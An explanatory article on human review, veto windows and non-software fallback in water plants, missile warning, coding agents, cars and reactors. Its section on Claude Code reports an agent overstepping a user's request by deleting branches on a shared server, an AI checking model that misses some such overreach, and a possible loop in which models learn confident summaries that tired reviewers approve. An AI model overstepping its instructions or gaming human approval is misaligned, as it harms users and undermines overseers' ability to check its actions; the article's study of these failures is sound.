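# Human review and analog fallback in high-stakes systems, and what to do when there is no time for either

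## What are human review and analog fallback, and why does time matter to both?

Human review and analog fallback are two safeguards for equipment controlled by software or artificial intelligence (AI). Human review means that a person checks what the machine proposes or does, and can refuse it. Analog fallback means that people keep a way to control the equipment without software. These safeguards predate AI, and an ordinary water plant can have both.

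At such a plant, a pump feeds chlorine into the water, and software adjusts the pump using a sensor further down the pipe that measures the remaining chlorine. An operator at a screen can reject a dose change. If the computer crashes or the power goes out, the operator can walk over and close a valve by hand. Regulators require parts of this arrangement. Wisconsin's administrative code allows automatic control of chemical feeders only if it can revert to manual control when necessary. The code also requires an interlock between the chemical pump and the well or service pump, so that the chemical pump doesn't keep feeding water that has stopped moving. Connecticut does not accept wiring the chemical pump to the well pump's motor starter as the only protection against overfeeding. Its guideline recommends adding at least a flow switch, which detects whether water is moving, because the motor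 can have power while the water stands still.

Interlocks and flow switches stop the pump without human action. They should be considered from the start, because some faults happen too fast for any operator to catch.

### Where the person stands

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person approves. For example, the software proposes a higher dose, but the pump keeps its old speed until the operator presses a key. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself unless the person watching stops it. For example, the new dose might take effect after two minutes unless the operator cancels it. In *automatic mode*, no person can approve or stop an individual action. People still shape what happens through pre-authorised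 rules, such as a ceiling on the chlorine dose. They decide in advance when the machine may act, and the machine applies those decisions to each case.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Nothing gets through a gate until someone opens it, whereas a process with a switch runs by default unless someone intervenes. If the operator is asleep or busy with another alarm, a system with a gate does nothing, while one with a switch carries out the machine's choice. Which is safer depends on whether acting or failing to act is more dangerous in that system. For example, a chlorine increase can often wait an hour for approval, but a car that needs to brake cannot wait at all.

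One machine can put the same person in all three positions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only after its driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. A driver who can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes trigger has some influence over the braking, but none in the moment. Baum and Laux class this as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. Under the narrower definition used here, it is automatic mode, because nobody can stop the individual act.

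Human review can also take place after the system has acted. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, reviewing at least five conversations a week. The tutors' comments could improve later answers, but by the time a tutor read a bad answer, a student had already read it.

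The terms for human review have no settled meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, sort the terms by risk, with a person in the loop for high-risk and medium-risk systems and on the loop for low-risk ones. This works tolerably for one of their examples, screening patients for a clinical trial. It fails when the stakes are high and time is short. In missile defence, for example, crews may have to choose between approving each shot (in the loop) and letting the system fire unless they object (on the loop). Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge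 the difficulty, noting that review can delay urgent decisions in emergency medicine.

None of these labels describes how well the person does the job. An operator who must click "approve" is in the loop even if they never read the screen. Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

### Levels and stages of automation

The older engineering literature used a finer scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely steered undersea robots, set out ten levels of automation that became the standard reference. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 10 the computer decides and acts, ignoring the person. Most of the argument about human review concerns the middle of the scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, in the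 later wording that Baum and Laux quote, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it reports afterwards.

Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind, not just one of the scale's nine increments, because the gate (the system waits for a person's approval) becomes a switch (the system acts unless a person vetoes it). Level 6 also introduces a time limit, but the scale doesn't record how long it is. A veto window of two seconds and one of two hours both count as level 6, though only the second gives a person any real chance to think.

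A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the water plant, a sensor measures the chlorine level, software compares it with the target, and software or a person then picks a dose and sets the pump. A plant might automate the first two stages completely and leave the last two to the operator.

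Human control is weaker in this arrangement than it sounds, because the operator who decides on the dose sees only what the automated stages have gathered and calculated. If the sensor is wrong, the operator and the software start from the same wrong number. A reviewer provides an independent check only if they have another source of information, such as a hand test of the water.

### What counts as a fallback

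Strictly, "analog" describes a signal that varies continuously, such as a voltage or a pressure. In discussions of safety, it has come to mean any control that does not depend on software, including hardwired circuits (fixed electrical circuits with no programmable computer), mechanical linkages, and hand-operated valves and breakers. People often confuse analog control with manual operation or disconnection from networks, which can leave a plant with less protection than its managers believe it has.

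Whether equipment is non-digital depends on its hardware. An analog device can be fully automatic and very fast. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, without software or an operator.

Manual operation means that a person controls the equipment, often through a computer. An operator who switches a pump to "manual" on a touch screen and types in a speed still needs the screen, the controller behind it and the controller's program all to be working.

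Disconnecting a controller from the internet cuts only its links to the outside, and the controller keeps running its program. Strangers can no longer reach it from abroad, which is a large gain, but it can still crash, and a technician's infected laptop can still corrupt it.

The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 involved more than one of these. Intruders knocked out industrial controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*. CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, told utilities to take such hardware off the internet, which is disconnection. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities in the affected states also switched to manual mode, and some told residents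 to boil their water. Neither disconnection nor manual mode required non-digital equipment, and a utility could do both and still be unable to run its pumps without a working controller.

AI adds one more layer that can fail. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies tell operators to keep failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-run process to "traditional automation or manual". Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Traditional automation here generally means a conventional program in an industrial controller. It is a sensible fallback when an AI model fails, but it doesn't help if an attacker has disabled the controllers.

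### Two safeguards for two kinds of failure

Suppose dirt on the chlorine sensor makes it read too low. The software, working as designed, raises the dose until the water is unsafe. A hand valve doesn't help until somebody realises it should be closed. An operator who finds the rising dose odd and tests a water sample before approving the increase prevents the harm.

If an intruder takes over the controller, the operator's power to refuse is useless, because the intruder can command the pump without the operator's approval and send false readings to the screen. The operator can still close the hand valve.

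Human review guards against a working machine that judges wrongly, while analog fallback guards against one that has failed or that someone else controls. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend both, advising operators to have failsafes and to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage, and that staff may misread its output. At a small plant, the same operator is likely to review the AI's output and turn the valve, so a decline in that person's skill can weaken both safeguards.

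Both have a second weakness, which is that people are slow. A reviewer has to read and think before answering. Someone has to notice that the computer has failed and then get to the valve. Of the devices described so far, only those that work without a person, such as the relief valve and the interlock, avoid this delay.

### Available time and required time

A simple comparison settles whether a plan can count on a person at all. *Available time* runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which action still helps. *Required time* is what a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. A person can be part of the protection only if

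available time > required time + margin.

In an invented example, the chlorine pump begins to overfeed at 2:00 in the morning, and an alarm sounds at 2:10. Treated water takes four hours to pass through a tank, so the first bad water would leave for people's homes at 6:00. The available time is 3 hours 50 minutes, counted from the alarm because nobody could have responded earlier. The operator needs 5 minutes to notice the alarm, 20 to test the water, 10 to decide, and 15 to reach the tank's outlet valve and close it. The total is 50 minutes, which leaves three hours to spare.

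If the same plant had a tank that the water crosses in 40 minutes, the bad water would leave at 2:40. The operator would have only 30 minutes to complete a response that takes 50, so even a competent operator would be too late. A faster alarm would recover at most ten minutes, which is not enough. A written instruction to close the valve first and test afterwards would help more, because it removes testing and deciding from the critical period and cuts the required time to 20 minutes. The decision would already have been made on an earlier day, when whoever wrote the instruction had time to think.

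That still leaves only ten minutes to spare, at an hour when the operator may be dozing or at the far end of the site. The margin exists because the required time varies with the person, the hour, and how many other alarms are sounding, so a plan based on the average time will fail when the operator needs longer.

When a reviewer handles many cases, the time required for each one also includes its wait in the queue. Someone who needs two minutes per decision can make 30 an hour. If the machine produces 60 cases an hour, the backlog grows until the reviewer either delays everything or stops reading. Mitchell and colleagues describe this problem in AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and produce material faster than their users can meaningfully review it.

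Enough time does not guarantee a good decision, since people with plenty of it still approve bad proposals. But when there is too little time, naming a person in the procedure adds no protection, and the designers have to slow the process down, detect trouble sooner, or let a device act under rules that people set beforehand.

Available time differs enormously between systems. The times below are orders of magnitude only.

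| Rough available time | Example | What a person can do about the single event |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A short circuit on a power line; the firing of an airbag | Nothing; engineers choose the settings in advance |
| About a second | Emergency braking in a car | Usually nothing |
| Seconds to minutes | Interception of a rocket or missile | At best, approve or veto |
| Tens of minutes | Some reactor faults, for which designers in several countries count on no operator action in the first 30 minutes | Diagnose the fault and follow a procedure |
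| Hours | A wrong chemical dose upstream of a large water tank | Test, consult a colleague, close a valve by hand |

A single system can include tasks with very different time limits. On a power grid, automatic relays have to cut off a short circuit within a fraction of a second, while the engineers who restore supply after a large blackout may work for hours and can discuss each step by telephone. Designers therefore have to decide separately for each task whether people or machines should control it.

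## How much does a human reviewer add when there is enough time?

A reviewer can help because people often know things that nobody gave the machine. The operator at the water plant may remember that a contractor worked on the chlorine sensor yesterday, which makes a sudden change in its reading less believable. People also tend to make different mistakes from machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals with AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their different errors partly cancelled out. A named reviewer also gives anyone harmed by the decision a person to hold accountable.

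The first two advantages matter only if the reviewer catches errors. In the experiments described here, people under no time pressure caught anywhere from about one error in seven to more than six in ten.

### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case for human review is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who refused to believe a computer's report of a missile attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow, where his job was to check alerts from satellites that watched American missile fields and to report real launches to his superiors. A siren went off and a screen showed the word "launch". About a minute later the siren sounded again, and the count eventually reached five missiles. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

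Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer's readouts. But he recalled thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that another group of specialists who watched the American missile forces had told him they had registered nothing. He was also suspicious because the target had passed all 28 or 29 of the computer's checks, and he doubted that a real one would have done so in those circumstances.

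*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that Petrov understood the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. This may have been his most important reason. The satellites had also joined the warning system only that year. The computer classified flashes of infrared light and could not take any of this into account.

The flashes probably came from the sun. In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line, and high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. If all the computer's checks used data from that one sensor, passing 28 of them was little more evidence than passing one. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the problem the next year by adding a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a different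 angle.

Petrov had minutes to decide, though no rule limited how long he could think before reporting. Ground radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of incoming warheads, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to perhaps 30. Every minute he used left less time for the people above him, and waiting for the ground radars to confirm or rule out an attack would have used up about half of the warning time. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when no missile had landed. He told the BBC that he had never been certain, and he put the odds at 50-50.

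It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The BBC's account treats retaliation as the standard Soviet response to such an alert, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a slower procedure. Soviet planners had considered and rejected launching missiles on a warning alone. After an alarm, the political and military leaders could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's account is much more detailed, and it implies that Petrov stopped a false alarm early, with several later chances to stop it remaining. Stopping it early was still valuable in one of the tensest autumns of the Cold War.

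This is also only one case. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* cautions against extrapolating from it, partly because nobody hears about the many times a warning system correctly stays silent. The decision may also have depended on who was on duty. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues, with the same rules and the same screen, would have passed the alarm on.

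### What a single review is worth

A simple formula shows when a reviewer is worth having:

value of review per decision = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·C − K

Here *p* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, so the first term is the harm that review prevents. The second term is the harm that review causes, where *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides and *C* is the loss from each of those overrides. *K* is the loss from the delay.

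Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time, an error causes a loss of 100 units, a wrong override causes a loss of 10, and delay causes none. The units could be thousands of dollars or any other measure. Four hypothetical reviewers get very different results under these assumptions.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (d) | Correct decisions overridden (f) | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
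| Careful | 50% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| Inattentive | 10% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 9.90 | −8.90 |

With these costs and a 2% rate of wrong overrides, a reviewer has to catch about 20% of errors to break even. Being more suspicious of every decision doesn't help by itself, because it raises both *d* and *f*. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so a useful reviewer has to be about ten times as likely to reject a bad decision as a good one. The careful reviewer is 25 times as likely, and the inattentive one only five times as likely.

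Improving the machine makes review harder to justify, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch but just as many good decisions to spoil. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, even the careful reviewer causes a net loss of 0.15 per decision. Review is then worthwhile only if an error causes a loss of about 400 or more. The argument for a human reviewer is therefore strongest where errors are rare but disastrous, as in nuclear warning.

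The formula holds *d* fixed, but in practice a reviewer's attention may fade as errors become rarer. It also leaves out the value of accountability. People may want someone to answer for the result even if that reviewer catches few errors.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

The largest body of evidence compares people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare results from different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

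The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (*g* = −0.23). Adding AI therefore usually helped a person, but whether adding a person helped a working AI system depended on which was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

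Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, then gave their own answer. The percentages are shares of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong on 27% of cases in both tasks. In the bird task, participants raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

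Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, lowers *d*. Distrusting a machine when it is right raises *f*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave AI advice too little weight when it was correct. A training course that only warns staff against trusting the machine could therefore reduce automation bias but make staff more likely to reject correct output.

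The 2024 result has held up, with some exceptions. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, which left open whether newer AI systems made better partners. The follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review, and finds the same pattern as the full 2024 review. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

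*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a clear exception. A conventional optimisation program and a language model proposed how much stock to order, and a person made the final decision. These teams did about 10% better than the person with the program or the language model with the program, whichever of those pairs did better.

These averages show that we can't assume a system is more accurate when a person has the final say, as the person did in more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 review. They don't settle how much a reviewer is worth in a high-stakes system. Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" sets a demanding standard, since a designer may not know in advance which one is better. Most of the 2024 experiments also scored ordinary accuracy or quality, whereas a reactor or a missile-warning system needs a reviewer mainly to catch the rare, catastrophic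 error.

Checking is harder still when nobody can define a correct answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about police forces that use general-purpose AI to summarise evidence or draft assessments. A face-matching program either finds the right person or doesn't, so its buyers can measure its error rate. But a summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. A reviewer who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice the omission, and the police force cannot easily measure either *p* or *d*.

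### When the reviewer becomes an excuse

Many governments nevertheless require a person to oversee the algorithms their agencies use. Green (2022, quoted in *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argued that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and a way to avoid blame for the results.

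The formula illustrates the second argument. With an error rate of 1% and no reviewer, the expected loss is 1.0 per decision. Suppose an agency buys a cheaper system that is wrong 3% of the time because a person will check it, and that person is the inattentive reviewer from the table. The expected loss rises to about 2.9. The reviewer catches some errors, but the expected loss would be much lower with the more accurate system and no reviewer.

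Green's first argument looks too sweeping if it means that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, since the participants in the bird task could. It still holds as a criticism of rules that require a reviewer but not a test of whether the reviewer catches errors. Wilson and colleagues add that a token reviewer can reduce people's protection. Some rights under the European Union's data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a person to the process may not have to honour those rights.

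Accountability also requires that the reviewer had a real chance to change the outcome. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors for three months. The tutors found the checking repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made a difference. A reviewer in that position can be blamed for a bad result they had little control over.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents have made this an everyday problem for programmers. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In its original mode, it asks for permission before many of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

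A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether reviewers are checking, someone has to slip in a command they should refuse.

Partway through a coding session, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This loss of attention is known as approval fatigue. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the testers had a deadline of only a few seconds, which would make review even harder.

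Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. The model blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, whereas they would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's. The testers therefore tended to miss the same commands as the model here, and adding their refusals to the model's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

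Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, so the details of the study matter. The testers worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with code they depend on. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

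A person should be good at judging what the user has agreed to, which is a weakness of the automated check. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Only the user knows which they meant, so the checking model has to guess. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the model missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

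Many users had already stopped reviewing. People have a strong reason to remove a safeguard that interrupts them hundreds of times a day. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off entirely.

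Mitchell and colleagues think the damage goes beyond a single session, because people become less able to judge an agent's work as they lose skill, a loss that CISA and its partners also warn about in industrial plants. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its failure. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train the next model on them, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

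One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions, and its user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. Researchers have measured the decline within a session. The long-term loss of skill and the feedback loop are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them.

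### Getting more from a reviewer

The most direct remedy is to ask for fewer reviews and save them for decisions where *p·L*, the expected loss from leaving the machine alone, is high. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans over taste rather than safety, but they were evidently reading them. The drop from 17% to 5% over a long session also suggests that fewer requests would help.

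The tutors' experience modestly supports selective review. When Faas and colleagues added a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, the tutors found the work more stimulating, although the study was small and did not test whether they caught more errors. The weakness of selective review is that someone or something has to choose what gets reviewed. If software decides which actions are consequential, the reviewer never sees the ones it wrongly classifies as minor.

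Another remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The method worked as a measurement in Anthropic's experiment, where one planted command per person was enough to show that there was very little checking behind a 97% approval rate. The experiment did not test whether regular planting also makes people more alert. It might, since a reviewer who expects an error every day has more reason to look for one. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to spot only the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

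A third approach is to have the person record a judgement before seeing the machine's. This prevents anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees shifts their own answer towards it. The medical study supports this approach indirectly, because errors can only cancel out if the people and the machines don't all copy the same mistake. Petrov had done something similar without planning to, because he already had a view of what an American attack would look like and could compare the alert with it.

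Designers can also divide the work between people and AI instead of having one check the other. In the 2024 review, only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The 2026 follow-up included more studies and found better results where people and AI divided the work. That comparison is exploratory because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

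Showing the reviewer the machine's reasons is popular, but the evidence for it is weaker. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the 2026 review, people improved more over their own performance when the AI's output came with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not report that explanations helped the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

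Judging first is the most demanding of these remedies, because the reviewer has to do the whole task instead of just reading an answer. The machine therefore saves much less labour than it was supposed to, and *K* increases. An extra ten minutes may be a minor drawback for a medical diagnosis or a change to a live computer system, but judging first is impossible when the whole decision has to take less time than that.

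## How long does a person need to make a sound decision?

A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. This reaction time is a poor guide to how fast an operator can step in, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that operators can do so quickly. In the laboratory, the participant is waiting for the light, knows what it means and has only one possible response. An operator may be doing something else, may see conflicting signals, and may have to choose between actions that each do some damage.

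In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly and Boring (2009) divide the operator's work into the same four steps that make up required time, from noticing to acting. They point out that people can fail at any step. The night operator with the chlorine alarm needed 50 minutes for all four, so saving a quarter of a second would have made no difference.

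Designers can speed up noticing with a louder alarm and acting with a motor on the valve. Understanding is harder to speed up, because it depends on how much the person already knew when the alarm sounded.

### The person who has only been watching

When a fault occurs, someone who has been running the process by hand already understands much of the situation, because they know what the readings were five minutes ago and what they last changed. Someone who has been watching a machine run it has to work this out after the alarm. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is slightly confusing, since the person may formally be on the loop, with full power to stop the machine, and still not know what is going on.

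Bainbridge noted in her 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", that operators in manually run plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from automatic controls in an emergency has no such time and must act on very little information. Designers also tend to automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the least familiar problems with little preparation. Bainbridge doubted that people could even keep watch over automatic controls, because research on vigilance suggested that a well-motivated person cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

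Her paper was an argument from industrial experience, with no measurements of its own. The best measurements now come from cars.

### Taking back control of a car

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a video while the car drives. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it asks the driver to take over. These takeovers are well suited to research because researchers know exactly when the request came and all the participants can drive.

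*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its range. In 520 cases that Zhang and colleagues collected from earlier work, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but individual study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over directly to the road.

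The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design because some drivers take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to hand control to an automated car and take it back with no time pressure. Taking it back took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those who had been monitoring the car. Some of the slowest may have been in no hurry, but a carmaker that allowed everyone three seconds would be relying on slow drivers to respond much faster in an emergency.

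A deliberate turn of the wheel also doesn't show that the driver has understood the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) put 30 Volvo employees in what looked like a self-driving car on public roads in Gothenburg. A second driver was controlling the car from the back seat with hidden controls. When a tone sounded and the message "Autopilot ending" appeared, participants had six seconds to take over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. One second after the request, only 8% of their gaze was on the road. That share did not return to the level of ordinary driving, a little over 70%, until about 15 seconds after the request, when they had been in charge of the car for at least nine seconds.

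The display was part of the problem, since a shrinking red bar on the instrument panel drew drivers' eyes away from the windscreen. A better design might save a few seconds. Practice did not help much, at least over four requests. The participants had also rehearsed the handover, knew that requests would come, and spent only four to six minutes in each automated stretch. A driver who has been reading for an hour could well do worse.

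Drivers also need time to make sense of the traffic around them. In a laboratory study, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the other cars. Participants needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to get the layout right, and 20 seconds or more to judge whether the other cars were going faster or slower than their own, according to the summary in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. The same article cites work in which drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of developing hazards.

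The figures below come from different experiments, so they don't form a single timeline. The distances are for a car travelling at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres a second.

| What the driver has done | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Made a first deliberate input (average in Liang and colleagues) | 2.7 seconds | 90 metres |
| Begun to reproduce the traffic layout correctly (Lu and colleagues) | 7 to 20 seconds | 230 to 670 metres |
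| Returned to a normal share of gaze on the road (Pipkorn and colleagues) | About 15 seconds | 500 metres |
| Judged the relative speed of other cars (Lu and colleagues) | 20 seconds or more | 670 metres or more |

People respond faster when they have less time, so a test that records only response speed will favour the shortest warning and can make a bad design look good. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took over in 2.89 seconds on average when they had 7 seconds before the hazard, and in 2.10 seconds when they had 5. But shorter warnings generally go with worse takeovers, partly because people overreact. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which 3 seconds' notice produced the fastest reactions and 7 seconds the safest ones, and another in which drivers' awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

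Heavy traffic can add more to a driver's response time than a phone conversation does. In another of the experiments, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 2.76 in light traffic with a phone conversation, and 3.52 in heavy traffic without one. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one study and no different in another.

Researchers have often used a warning of 7 seconds, and several concluded that it was too short. Liang and colleagues compared the warnings that experimenters recommended with measured takeover times, and found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a buffer of 6 seconds. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time from cabin sensors and traffic information and adding a buffer, rather than making every warning longer, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Prediction seems sensible for a motorway exit, which the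 car can detect in advance. It helps much less when a sensor fails without notice or a pedestrian steps out, and in those cases the car has to brake or steer by itself.

### The nuclear industry's thirty minutes

Reactor designers can often give operators time to think by installing automatic pumps and enough stored water to keep the plant safe in the meantime. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically for any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response in less than 30 minutes, and that operators should not need to act for approximately the first 30 minutes.

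ONR describes the half hour as a design principle, and it did not come from timing operators. The principle is based on the assumption that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms whose cause they don't yet know. A measured time would differ for every fault and control room. A fixed half hour also prevents designers from justifying a smaller tank or a cheaper pump by assuming a faster crew.

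The clock starts when the control room shows the operators that a safety system is needed. From then on,

earliest time at which the analysis may count on an action = the later of 30 minutes and the time the operators are estimated to be ready.

Suppose analysts cautiously estimate that a crew will need 12 minutes to understand a fault and plan its response, and 8 more to carry it out. The crew might finish at 20 minutes, but the safety analysis still has to assume that they start at 30 and finish at 38, and the plant has to be able to stay safe until then. The 18 minutes between 12 and 30 are the margin for a crew that is slower than expected. If the crew needed 40 minutes to be ready, the analysis would have to assume that they start at 40, and the plant would have to stay safe until they finished at 48.

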